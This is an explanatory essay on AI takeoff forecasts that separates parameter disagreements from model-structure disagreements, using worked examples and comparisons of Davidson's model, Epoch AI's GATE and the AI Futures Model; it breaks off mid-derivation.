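# Parameter disagreement and model-structure disagreement in AI takeoff forecasts

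## What a takeoff forecast is made of, and two ways to disagree with it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to far surpassing humans at nearly all of it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each generation could then build a more capable successor, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People disagree about how long a takeoff would last. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out a scale that AI Impacts, a research group, summarises as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

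Much recent work concerns one route to takeoff, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, without additional hardware. AI already does some of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Forecasters disagree widely about whether this feedback loop will then speed up or stall. Some use the same model with different numbers, while others reject the model itself.

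### Outcome, structure and parameters

A quantitative takeoff forecast has the form

outcome = structure(parameters).

The outcome is whatever the forecaster wants to know, usually the number of years between two milestones. A parameter is a number the model needs as input, such as how fast research gets harder. The structure is everything else: which quantities the model contains, which of them affect which, and the form of the equations that relate them. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, divides a distance (how much more computing power and algorithmic progress the later AI needs) by the speed at which developers cover it. The size of the distance is a parameter, while treating takeoff as a distance that more computing power and better algorithms can cover is part of the structure.

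Published forecasts usually add two steps to this scheme. Forecasters are unsure of their inputs, so they run the model many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range and report the spread of results. Many then adjust the result by judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, invites readers to substitute their own parameter values, and it reports final estimates that its forecasters moved away from the model's output. One of them lengthened a forecast partly because the model leaves out shortages of training data. This adjustment is a structural correction, because the forecaster thinks the model is missing a cause and estimates its effect without writing an equation for it.

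Two forecasters have a parameter disagreement if they accept the same model structure but put different values into it. They have a structural disagreement if they differ about which causes belong in the model or how those causes connect. Most real disputes contain some of each. The swap test is a way to separate them: one forecaster's model is rerun with the other's values, and any resulting reduction in the gap between their forecasts is attributed to parameters, while the remaining gap must have another source.

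### Ten doublings

In an invented example, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, want to know how many years will pass before AI does nearly all cognitive work. They agree that this requires software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given amount of computing power yields, to double ten times. They also agree that the first doubling takes 6 months, that AI already does all the research, that the amount of hardware stays fixed, and that everyone uses the finished AI as soon as it exists.

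Ada and Ben disagree about one number, the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Economists have estimated the same quantity for computer hardware, crop yields and medical innovation, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* recounts. Ada thinks r is 1.2 for AI software, while Ben thinks it is 0.8.

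Two assumptions turn r into a length of time. With A for efficiency and R for cumulative effort, in suitable units, they are:

- A = R^r, which restates the definition of r;
- effort per month is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

The first assumption can be turned around to give R = A^(1/r). When efficiency doubles from A to 2A, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and so each doubling demands 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But the AI workforce supplying that effort is also twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. Time is effort divided by the rate at which effort arrives, so each doubling takes

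2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With Ada's value of r, the effort needed grows 1.78-fold with each doubling while the workforce grows twofold, so progress accelerates. With Ben's, the effort needed grows 2.38-fold, so the workforce cannot keep up and each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 1, the two grow at the same rate and every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes q = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 6 × (1 − q^10)/(1 − q) months in total whenever q differs from 1.

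| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 12.3 years | 82 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |

Ada expects the event in about 3.1 years and Ben in about 12.3. This is a pure parameter disagreement, because Ben would get Ada's answer if he used her r. The last column shows that how much one parameter matters can depend on another. If both thought twenty doublings were necessary, the same dispute over r would separate them by 78 years instead of 9.

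Both values are plausible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability, given the model and the data) are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three contain both Ada's and Ben's values. The estimates could be too high because computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to research effort may have come from hardware. Most of them also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

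The example assumes that twice as many researchers working at once get twice as much done, whereas the published models use a separate parameter for this effect. Chan and colleagues use a more general equation, in which λ is how much a larger workforce speeds up research at a given moment and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Then r = λ/β, the threshold is still r = 1, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. With the same r of about 1.39 but λ fixed at 1, as in the example, the figure would be 82%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r, and that progress will accelerate, but still disagree about the pace. Using these averages and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would be ten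 times faster after about a year and a half.

### Changing the structure

A third forecaster, Clara, accepts the calculation so far and shares Ben's r of 0.8, but she thinks he and Ada have left out the time organisations will need to reorganise around the AI once it exists. She puts this at 20 years and thinks better software cannot shorten it. There is some precedent for a delay that long. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite research on the electrification of American factories in which productivity gains lagged initial adoption by two to four decades, though they doubt that AI must repeat the pattern, since software spreads much faster than electric motors.

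With adoption added, the total is about 23 years at r = 1.2 and about 32 years at r = 0.8. The disagreement over r still moves the date by 9 years, because adoption adds the same fixed delay to both totals. But the higher total is now only 1.4 times the lower one, compared with four times in the original model. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AI in about three years or about twelve would need to know r if they used Ada's model, but would do better to ask about adoption if they used Clara's.

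Ada forecasts 3.1 years and Clara forecasts 32.3, a gap of about 29. In the swap test, if Clara uses Ada's r, her forecast falls to 23.1 years, which closes a little under a third of the gap. The remaining 20 years come from the difference in model structure. The split is the same if Ada uses Clara's r instead.

The result of a swap test can depend on whose model is used. Suppose Clara thinks adoption starts today and runs alongside the research, and the event happens when both have finished. Her forecast is then 20 years at either value of r, because even Ben's slow research finishes within that time. If Ada takes Clara's r, Ada's forecast rises from 3.1 to 12.3 years, which closes more than half of the gap. If Clara takes Ada's r, her forecast stays at 20 years. The same two people with the same numbers therefore have mostly a parameter disagreement when the test is run in Ada's model and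 an entirely structural one when it is run in Clara's. Anyone reporting a swap test needs to state whose model they used, and running it in both is better.

Clara's delay is outside the feedback loop, so it didn't change the 9-year gap in the first version. A change inside the loop can have a much larger effect. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which adding researchers to a fixed stock of hardware helps only partially. They estimate that this would cut the effective returns to about a third of the measured ones, and put them all below 1. In the ten-doublings example, the same assumption makes research effort grow with the cube root of efficiency instead of in proportion to it. Ada's 3.1 years become about 37, and Ben's 12.3 become more than 300. This structural change makes the dispute over r far more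 important, and "r = 1.2" no longer implies acceleration.

Other structural changes hardly matter over ten doublings. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that most models leave out what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. On Ada's numbers each doubling is shorter than the last without limit, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 4.6 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and he shows that it could not unless the generation time shrank towards zero. One practical reason to doubt that it would shrink that far is that training runs of leading models can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. If no doubling can take less than three months, Ada's total over ten doublings rises from 3.1 years to 3.3, and Ben's does not change. Ord's objection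 is structural, and it is decisive for the long-run mathematics, but a forecaster who only needs ten doublings can almost ignore it. Over twenty doublings it matters more, raising Ada's total from 4.1 years to 5.8.

### Why the boundary moves

The line between the two kinds of disagreement depends on which model one draws it in. Ada and Clara disagree about whether adoption takes time of its own. But one can write a larger model in which

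total time = research time + (1 − s) × 20 years,

where s is the share of the adoption period that better software can remove. Setting s to 1 gives Ada's model, and setting it to 0 gives Clara's. At s = 0.5 the totals are about 13 years for Ada's r and 22 for Ben's. Each of the original models is now nested in the larger one, that is, it is the special case that results from fixing one parameter. What looked like a disagreement about causes has become a disagreement about the value of s, and in principle someone could go and measure it.

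One side of the argument over computing power holds that clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, while the other holds that ideas eventually need large experiments to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express both views with one equation. The views differ only in the value of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

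The conversion works only if both sides accept the larger model. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists' case for a bottleneck follows once the reader accepts the formula, so a critic can still reject the formula. Clara could reject her formula too. She might believe that institutions adopt a technology by making mistakes with it and writing rules in response, and that rapid change in the technology slows this process because each new system undoes part of what people learned from the last. No value of s between 0 and 1 expresses that view. If Ada treats it as a low value of s, she has misread the objection, and her evidence about s won't change Clara's mind.

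A disagreement about a parameter can also turn out to be a disagreement about structure. A single number like r depends on many assumptions, so two people who quote different values may have measured different things. Chan and colleagues count only research labour as the input, while the best-known estimates for other fields count all research spending, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. The output is also hard to measure. Software can improve by doing the same tasks more efficiently or by doing tasks that no earlier system could do, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how one measure should weigh the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency returns and capability returns separately. Whether an explosion occurs in that model depends on a third quantity, the "binding returns", which is derived from the other two. Two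 forecasters who had argued over whether r was 0.8 or 1.2 might find, using such a model, that both were right because one had estimated efficiency returns and the other capability returns.

The form of the equation is also an assumption. The standard models make the speed of progress proportional to efficiency raised to some power. (Ord calls this power r, but it equals 1 + λ − β and so differs from the r used here, although both have a threshold of 1.) Within this family, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that other equations, such as one that makes the speed proportional to A × log(A), give growth that is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Economists call exponential growth itself a knife-edge case, since it requires the power to be exactly 1, and Ord grants that the narrow zone just beyond it may look even less likely. But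 no value of the power produces A × log(A), and Ord points out that this judgement depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. He seems right about the logic. Even a wide distribution over r leaves out uncertainty about whether the power-law form is correct, so a forecast that reports only the spread from its parameters will look more certain than it should.

### One word, several outcomes

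Some forecasters appear to disagree because they are predicting different events, not because their parameters or model structures differ. Ada, Ben and Clara were all forecasting the same event, the point at which AI does nearly all cognitive work. Suppose Ada had instead forecast when an AI capable of this would first exist in a laboratory, and had answered 3.1 years. A colleague who uses the same r and shares Clara's view of adoption forecasts when that AI will be used throughout the economy, and answers 23.1 years. Their answers differ by 20 years, but they may agree about everything. Sarma and colleagues give a similar example, in which a researcher predicts human-level AI by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be correct.

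The word "takeoff" can cause this confusion because people define it differently. Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI and ends at superintelligence. Davidson's starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them, which is roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's definition counts what organisations could automate within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have done so. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* measures takeoff from an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff to one far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

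Even careful readers confuse these periods. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to the harm that shifting definitions do, but then describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's period. Anyone who took Davidson's median from their summary would apply it to the wrong period.

The remedy is to restate both forecasts for the same event before running a swap test. Sometimes this only requires reading the definitions, but often it requires a separate model of how the two events are connected. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but adds little to the economy until it is almost able to transform it. By Christiano's definition, takeoff in that world could still be fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic growth as a measure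 of takeoff speed. Converting a date for a capability into a date for economic growth requires assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and which tasks limit output, and the structural disagreements can return at that step.

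## Task-automation models of the whole economy

The ten-doublings example began with AI already doing all the research. A real takeoff would start earlier, with AI doing part of the work, people doing the rest and investors deciding how many chips to buy. Task-automation models cover this earlier period by splitting work into tasks and deriving growth or research speed from the share that AI can perform. Two of them, Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, cover the whole economy. They share many mechanisms, but forecasters have mostly argued about the parameter values in Davidson's model and the structure of GATE.

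### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson measured AI development in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Its unit is the effective FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms for the same result, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. The measure assumes that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and his median estimate of the compute needed to train it with 2020 algorithms was 10^36 FLOP.

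In Davidson's model, takeoff spans the gap between the training compute needed for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed for AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he thought anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence was thin and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough to close the gap, which makes almost five orders of magnitude. In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically" by his own account, Davidson took a tenfold increase in brain size to be enough, which implied a gap of about two orders of magnitude. But if the hardest tasks required training on problems that take months instead of seconds, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

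The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which equals

software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The growth rates of these quantities add up. Davidson set them from past trends and a guess about investors, who in the model "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Spending on the largest training run then roughly triples each year until the run uses as large a share of the world's chips as it can, and afterwards doubles about every three years. Each doubling of cumulative research spending gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The 1.25 corresponds to r in the ten-doublings example and is close to Ada's value.

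Automation then raises the speed. Suppose AI can do a share x of the tasks in some activity and people move to the rest. If AI merely matches human output per task, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as many people as before, and total output rises by that factor. If AI labour is unlimited, the gain depends on how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Davidson combined the tasks with a standard formula from economics,

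output = (average of T^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ),

where T is the labour on a task and ρ is negative when tasks hold each other up. With ρ negative, T^ρ shrinks to zero as T grows without limit, so the tasks AI has taken over drop out of the average. If L is the labour each task had at the start, the human tasks contribute (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ, and raising this to the power 1/ρ gives L × (1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1). Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ makes the largest possible gain 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by something between two and eight, and automating three quarters by something between 4 and 64.

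Davidson used the same formula for GDP, hardware research and software research. He also reserved some tasks for machines and equipment, or in software research for the computing power that experiments use, so even unlimited AGI has a limited effect. His "wild guess" was that, without more capital, unlimited AGI would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Faster research makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI do more tasks and speeds up research again.

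Davidson built up his estimate in stages:

| What the calculation included | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Automation as well, at best-guess settings | 5 years |
| Random draws of the inputs | 4 years |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

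Adding automation, a structural change, shortened takeoff by seven years. The later steps changed only parameters and shortened it by another two. But the change in the median understates the parameters' effect. Across 10,000 random draws, takeoff lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 at the 90th, a fifteenfold spread, whereas automation shortened it by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson adjusted the model's output because it left out data shortages, delays in deploying AI and sudden jumps in capability. He gave a substantial jump a probability of about 6%. He kept the median at three years but lowered the 10th percentile to 0.3 years and raised the 90th to 20. He thought some of the missing factors would speed takeoff up and others would slow it down, so they widened his forecast without moving the median.

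### What the sliders did

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website that accompanied the report, where anyone could enter their own inputs and see how the curves changed. People who disagreed with Davidson could now list the settings they would change. One forecaster who expected AGI much sooner suggested a training requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 10^36, a gap of 100 instead of 10,000, and software returns of 2.5 instead of 1.25. Others can then investigate each difference, for instance by checking whether Davidson had good reason to halve the estimate of software returns drawn from the data.

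Adjusting the sliders can also show that a parameter does not explain a dispute. Another forecaster had a median requirement of about 10^32 FLOP and gave a 2% probability of transformative AI before 2030. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the model gave about a 28% probability of full automation by then. The tenfold difference in this input presumably explains little of that gap, so most of it would come from the other inputs, the difference between the two milestones, or the model's structure.

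Davidson also moved each input from its most conservative to its most aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. the effective compute needed to train AGI;
2. the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them;
3. how much doubling the research effort speeds up research at a given moment;
4. the returns to software research;
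5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy;
6. how strongly the tasks AI cannot yet do hold up research;
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

Epoch AI calls this a superficial sensitivity analysis, which is fair because the ranking partly reflects how wide a range Davidson gave each input. Varying one input at a time also misses combinations in which two inputs amplify each other. A second set of random draws does support ranking the training requirement first. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

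The requirement for AGI strongly affects takeoff speed, partly because a low requirement limits how wide the gap can be, given that the AI of 2023 was plainly short of 20%. With a low requirement, developers would also enter takeoff while using a small share of the world's chips, which would leave them room to expand quickly. If the requirement is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of effective compute.

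### New data in the old model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040 at the settings he chose, slightly earlier than the median of his random draws. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than those settings implied. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The forecast shifted by about ten years with no change in the model's structure, partly because of better measurement. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but by early 2025 the rate was near twelvefold in Epoch AI's trend data. Without any help from AI, growth of four orders of magnitude takes ten years at the old rate and less than four years at the new one. Changing only the growth rate moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

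The rest of the shift comes from a lower training requirement, which is harder to call data. It starts from a judgement that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though any figure from 1% to 10% is defensible. Davidson's curve relating effective compute to automation then implies that AGI needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, several thousand times less than he had assumed. That change alone brings full automation forward to 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. This part of the revision depends on the model's structure, since anyone who rejects the curve has no reason to accept the new requirement.

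The revised settings have held up reasonably well so far. With some allowance for slower growth in computing power, they imply that AI will be able to automate a little over 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's figure for August 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, was 26%. The measures differ, since Anthropic's covers one company and counts work done under high-level supervision, while Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. The new settings changed the forecast date far more than the speed, since the time from 20% to full automation fell only from about four years to two or three.

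### What GATE adds

Davidson assumed a rate at which investment would rise once investors recognized AI's potential. *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, derives this rate. A hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of consumption over time. If the expected returns to automation are large, the planner invests early, and the resulting growth funds further investment.

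The model has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, with steep extra costs for expanding the stock of chips quickly and upper limits on hardware and software efficiency. The second turns effective compute into automation. Below a threshold, AI automates no additional tasks. Above it, the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100%. The third combines AI and human labour using the formula Davidson used, then adds capital and, optionally, an input in fixed supply, such as land. The model has over forty parameters in all, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

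Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that at GATE's default settings world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive", requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, a slightly stronger bottleneck than Davidson's. By the formula above, automating 30% of tasks can then multiply effective labour by at most about 2.5. The bottleneck severely limits the total gain, but a gain of that size spread over five years is still 20% a year.

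Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default results "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider its growth rate of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely. The model therefore has optional additions for investors' uncertainty, for research whose benefits go to other firms, and for workers who cannot change tasks. If no workers can change tasks, the largest gain in effective labour from automating half of all tasks falls from 5.8-fold to 2.9-fold. With all the additions switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

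The model's investment figures are far above actual spending. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner will pay a great deal to automate their work sooner. At the default settings it spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Accounting for uncertainty and lost research benefits lowers this only to about 15%. When Epoch AI announced the model, it described compute investment of 10% of world output as roughly a fiftyfold increase on actual levels. Potlogea and Ho take the discrepancy as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Investment was the output that anyone could check immediately, and because it was so far off, there is reason to trust the growth figures less.

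### What its authors leave out

*GATE* sorts its weaknesses into uncertain parameters and structural simplifications, and warns that trying more parameter values cannot fully make up for the simplifications. Some of the simplifications make growth too slow. For example, the model contains no technological progress outside AI, although faster progress in every field is one of the main reasons economists expect AI to matter. This omission was made to keep the model solvable, not because of a belief about the economy. If AI also raised general productivity, many settings would produce growth that goes to infinity, and the planner's problem would become very hard to analyse.

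Other assumptions push the opposite way. In the model, data never runs short, and AI can replace a human worker at any task without a robot body. A single planner replaces competing companies. Workers switch tasks instantly, or never if the optional restriction is on. The list of tasks is fixed, so people cannot move into kinds of work that do not yet exist. All progress in algorithms counts as effective compute, with no separate measure for new capabilities. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. Adding more bottlenecks would not obviously help because, as Potlogea and Ho point out, modellers who keep adding them until the output looks reasonable may only be building in the answer they wanted.

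Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. The *Epoch impact report 2025* calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI's effects that Epoch AI's staff know of, but lists calibration with real-world data among the remaining work.

### Why some modellers reject the framework

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. This is fairly close to the date Davidson's model gives with newer data, so the date is not the main source of the disagreement. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, has said that he disagrees with GATE's parameter values and, to some extent, with its framework.

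Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. He thought it explained better than earlier models how automation earns money that then pays for chip factories. But he called its treatment of the hardest questions fatal, because it was "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He thought, but wasn't sure, that no change of parameters would make up for the modelling choices he rejected. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so his verdict alone is limited evidence. The economist Ben Golub reviewed the same model favourably and expected it to have a real impact.

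The equations support Greenblatt on the main point. In Epoch AI's documentation the growth rate of software efficiency S is

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

slowed further as S nears its upper limit. Here I is the money spent on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. The number of AI researchers does not appear. In the ten-doublings example, software that was twice as efficient ran twice as many researchers on the same chips. In GATE a dollar of research spending buys the same effort at every date, even if better software has made an AI researcher a thousand times cheaper to run. Software can speed up its own improvement only by enlarging the economy that pays for research.

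On a steady path, S grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. With Davidson's returns of 1.25, making software a hundred times as efficient would take about 40 times the spending. To achieve that within a year, the whole economy would have to grow at a rate above 1,000%, which Potlogea and Ho call absurd. They therefore say that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE. Ada could not represent her view in GATE by raising r, because the model lacks the link from better software to more research labour that makes r matter in her argument.

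A swap test also fails here because GATE cannot estimate how long AI would take to go from AGI to superintelligence. Its share of automated tasks stops at 100%, and it treats an AI worker only as equivalent to some number of human workers. Davidson expected the transition to take less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold.

Davidson's 2023 model has two feedback loops, one through software research and one through the economy. GATE keeps only the loop through the economy. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden, holds computing power constant and simulates software progress alone.

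### Broad automation or automated research

Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Matthew Barnett, who worked on its parameter settings, have defended a view elsewhere that fits the model's design. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy, and that automating research will play a minor part even once it is possible.

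Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth. Labour productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to private and public research. Investment in capital accounts for about half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Erdil and Barnett consider the objection that such data understate the effect of research, since much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. They reply that even if research caused all the productivity growth that capital and labour do not explain, published estimates would still imply that it has only half the effect of labour.

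This argument is good on where most of the money will be but weaker on takeoff speed, because research on AI software could add little to output directly and still determine how soon AI can do all other jobs. To rule that out, Erdil and Barnett need a separate claim, that researchers cannot improve software very far without more computing power for experiments. They grant that if research effort were the only input, a software explosion would be about as likely as not. The remaining dispute is over how well research labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu's equation expresses as a parameter.

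Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will take over many routine jobs before it can do all the work of a scientist, whereas many people expect it to automate science first and everything else afterwards. They went through 14 tasks that make up the job of a medical scientist and judged that only six require only abstract reasoning. Of the five most important tasks, just one qualified. The rest call for laboratory work, coordination with other people or long projects. They argue that the public will therefore have lived through several waves of disruption before growth becomes explosive.

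However, medical science is a poor guide to AI research. AI research happens largely on computers, and a bad idea usually leads to nothing worse than a failed experiment. Few regulations restrict it, and the companies best placed to automate the research already do it themselves. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts the reverse order on similar grounds. It argues that developers concentrate on skills that speed up their own research, so researchers experience automation early and gradually, while teachers and novelists experience it later and more abruptly.

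Some critics also object that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything. In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors agreed with this prediction but denied that it refutes the thesis. The reply seems right, because AI that can do every job can do the ordinary ones too, and those make up most of the economy. But it doesn't settle which jobs AI will automate first.

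In Davidson's model, the order in which tasks are automated is a parameter. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened his median takeoff from about four years to three. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order and Davidson is right about everything else, his median should change by roughly a year. GATE cannot represent this disagreement because, according to Epoch AI's documentation, it does not specify which tasks are automated first.

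The steep rise in Anthropic's figure between March and August 2026 is early evidence against the view that AI research will be automated only after most other work, though it doesn't measure how quickly other jobs changed over the same months. In 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. O\*NET is the American survey of occupations from which Erdil and Barnett took their list for medical scientists. Rating its ordinary jobs on the same scale each year would show whether their automation is ahead of or behind that of AI research.

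## The AI Futures Model and its predecessor

The AI Futures Model is mostly about a loop that GATE leaves out, in which better AI software directly speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it in December 2025 to replace the models it had published with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff. The new model covers one leading AI company and omits the wider economy. Two of its creators, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, run it with their own parameters and publish separate forecasts, so any gap between their runs is a parameter disagreement. Lifland also supplied parameters for the older models, so one forecaster can be compared across two model structures.

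### Three stages

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The same equations apply throughout, but people stop contributing to one kind of work after another.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. The forecasters date this milestone using AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures time horizons on software tasks. The forecasters guess the horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend METR's trend until it reaches that length. They plot the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time because the milestone should come later if the company buys chips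 more slowly, and sooner if AI speeds up the company's research. They also allow for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last.

As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The model uses the same formula as Davidson to combine work on different tasks, but sets ρ to −2, which makes bottlenecks tighter than his −0.5 does. The benefit of coders working in parallel grows only with roughly the square root of their number. Experiments need both code and computing power, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

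The second stage automates research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best human and which makes human researchers obsolete. In the model,

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments,

and software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to research effort × S^(−β), where β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

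In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. The model tracks two milestones for general ability, though its creators call the step from research ability to general ability very rough. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats leading human specialists at almost every kind of intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

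Whether this stage accelerates depends mainly on research taste. Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and only taste improves. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of software efficiency, research effort is proportional to S^m, so S grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). Research speed doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). Each doubling of research speed therefore takes

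(2^(1/m))^(β − m) = 2^(β/m − 1)

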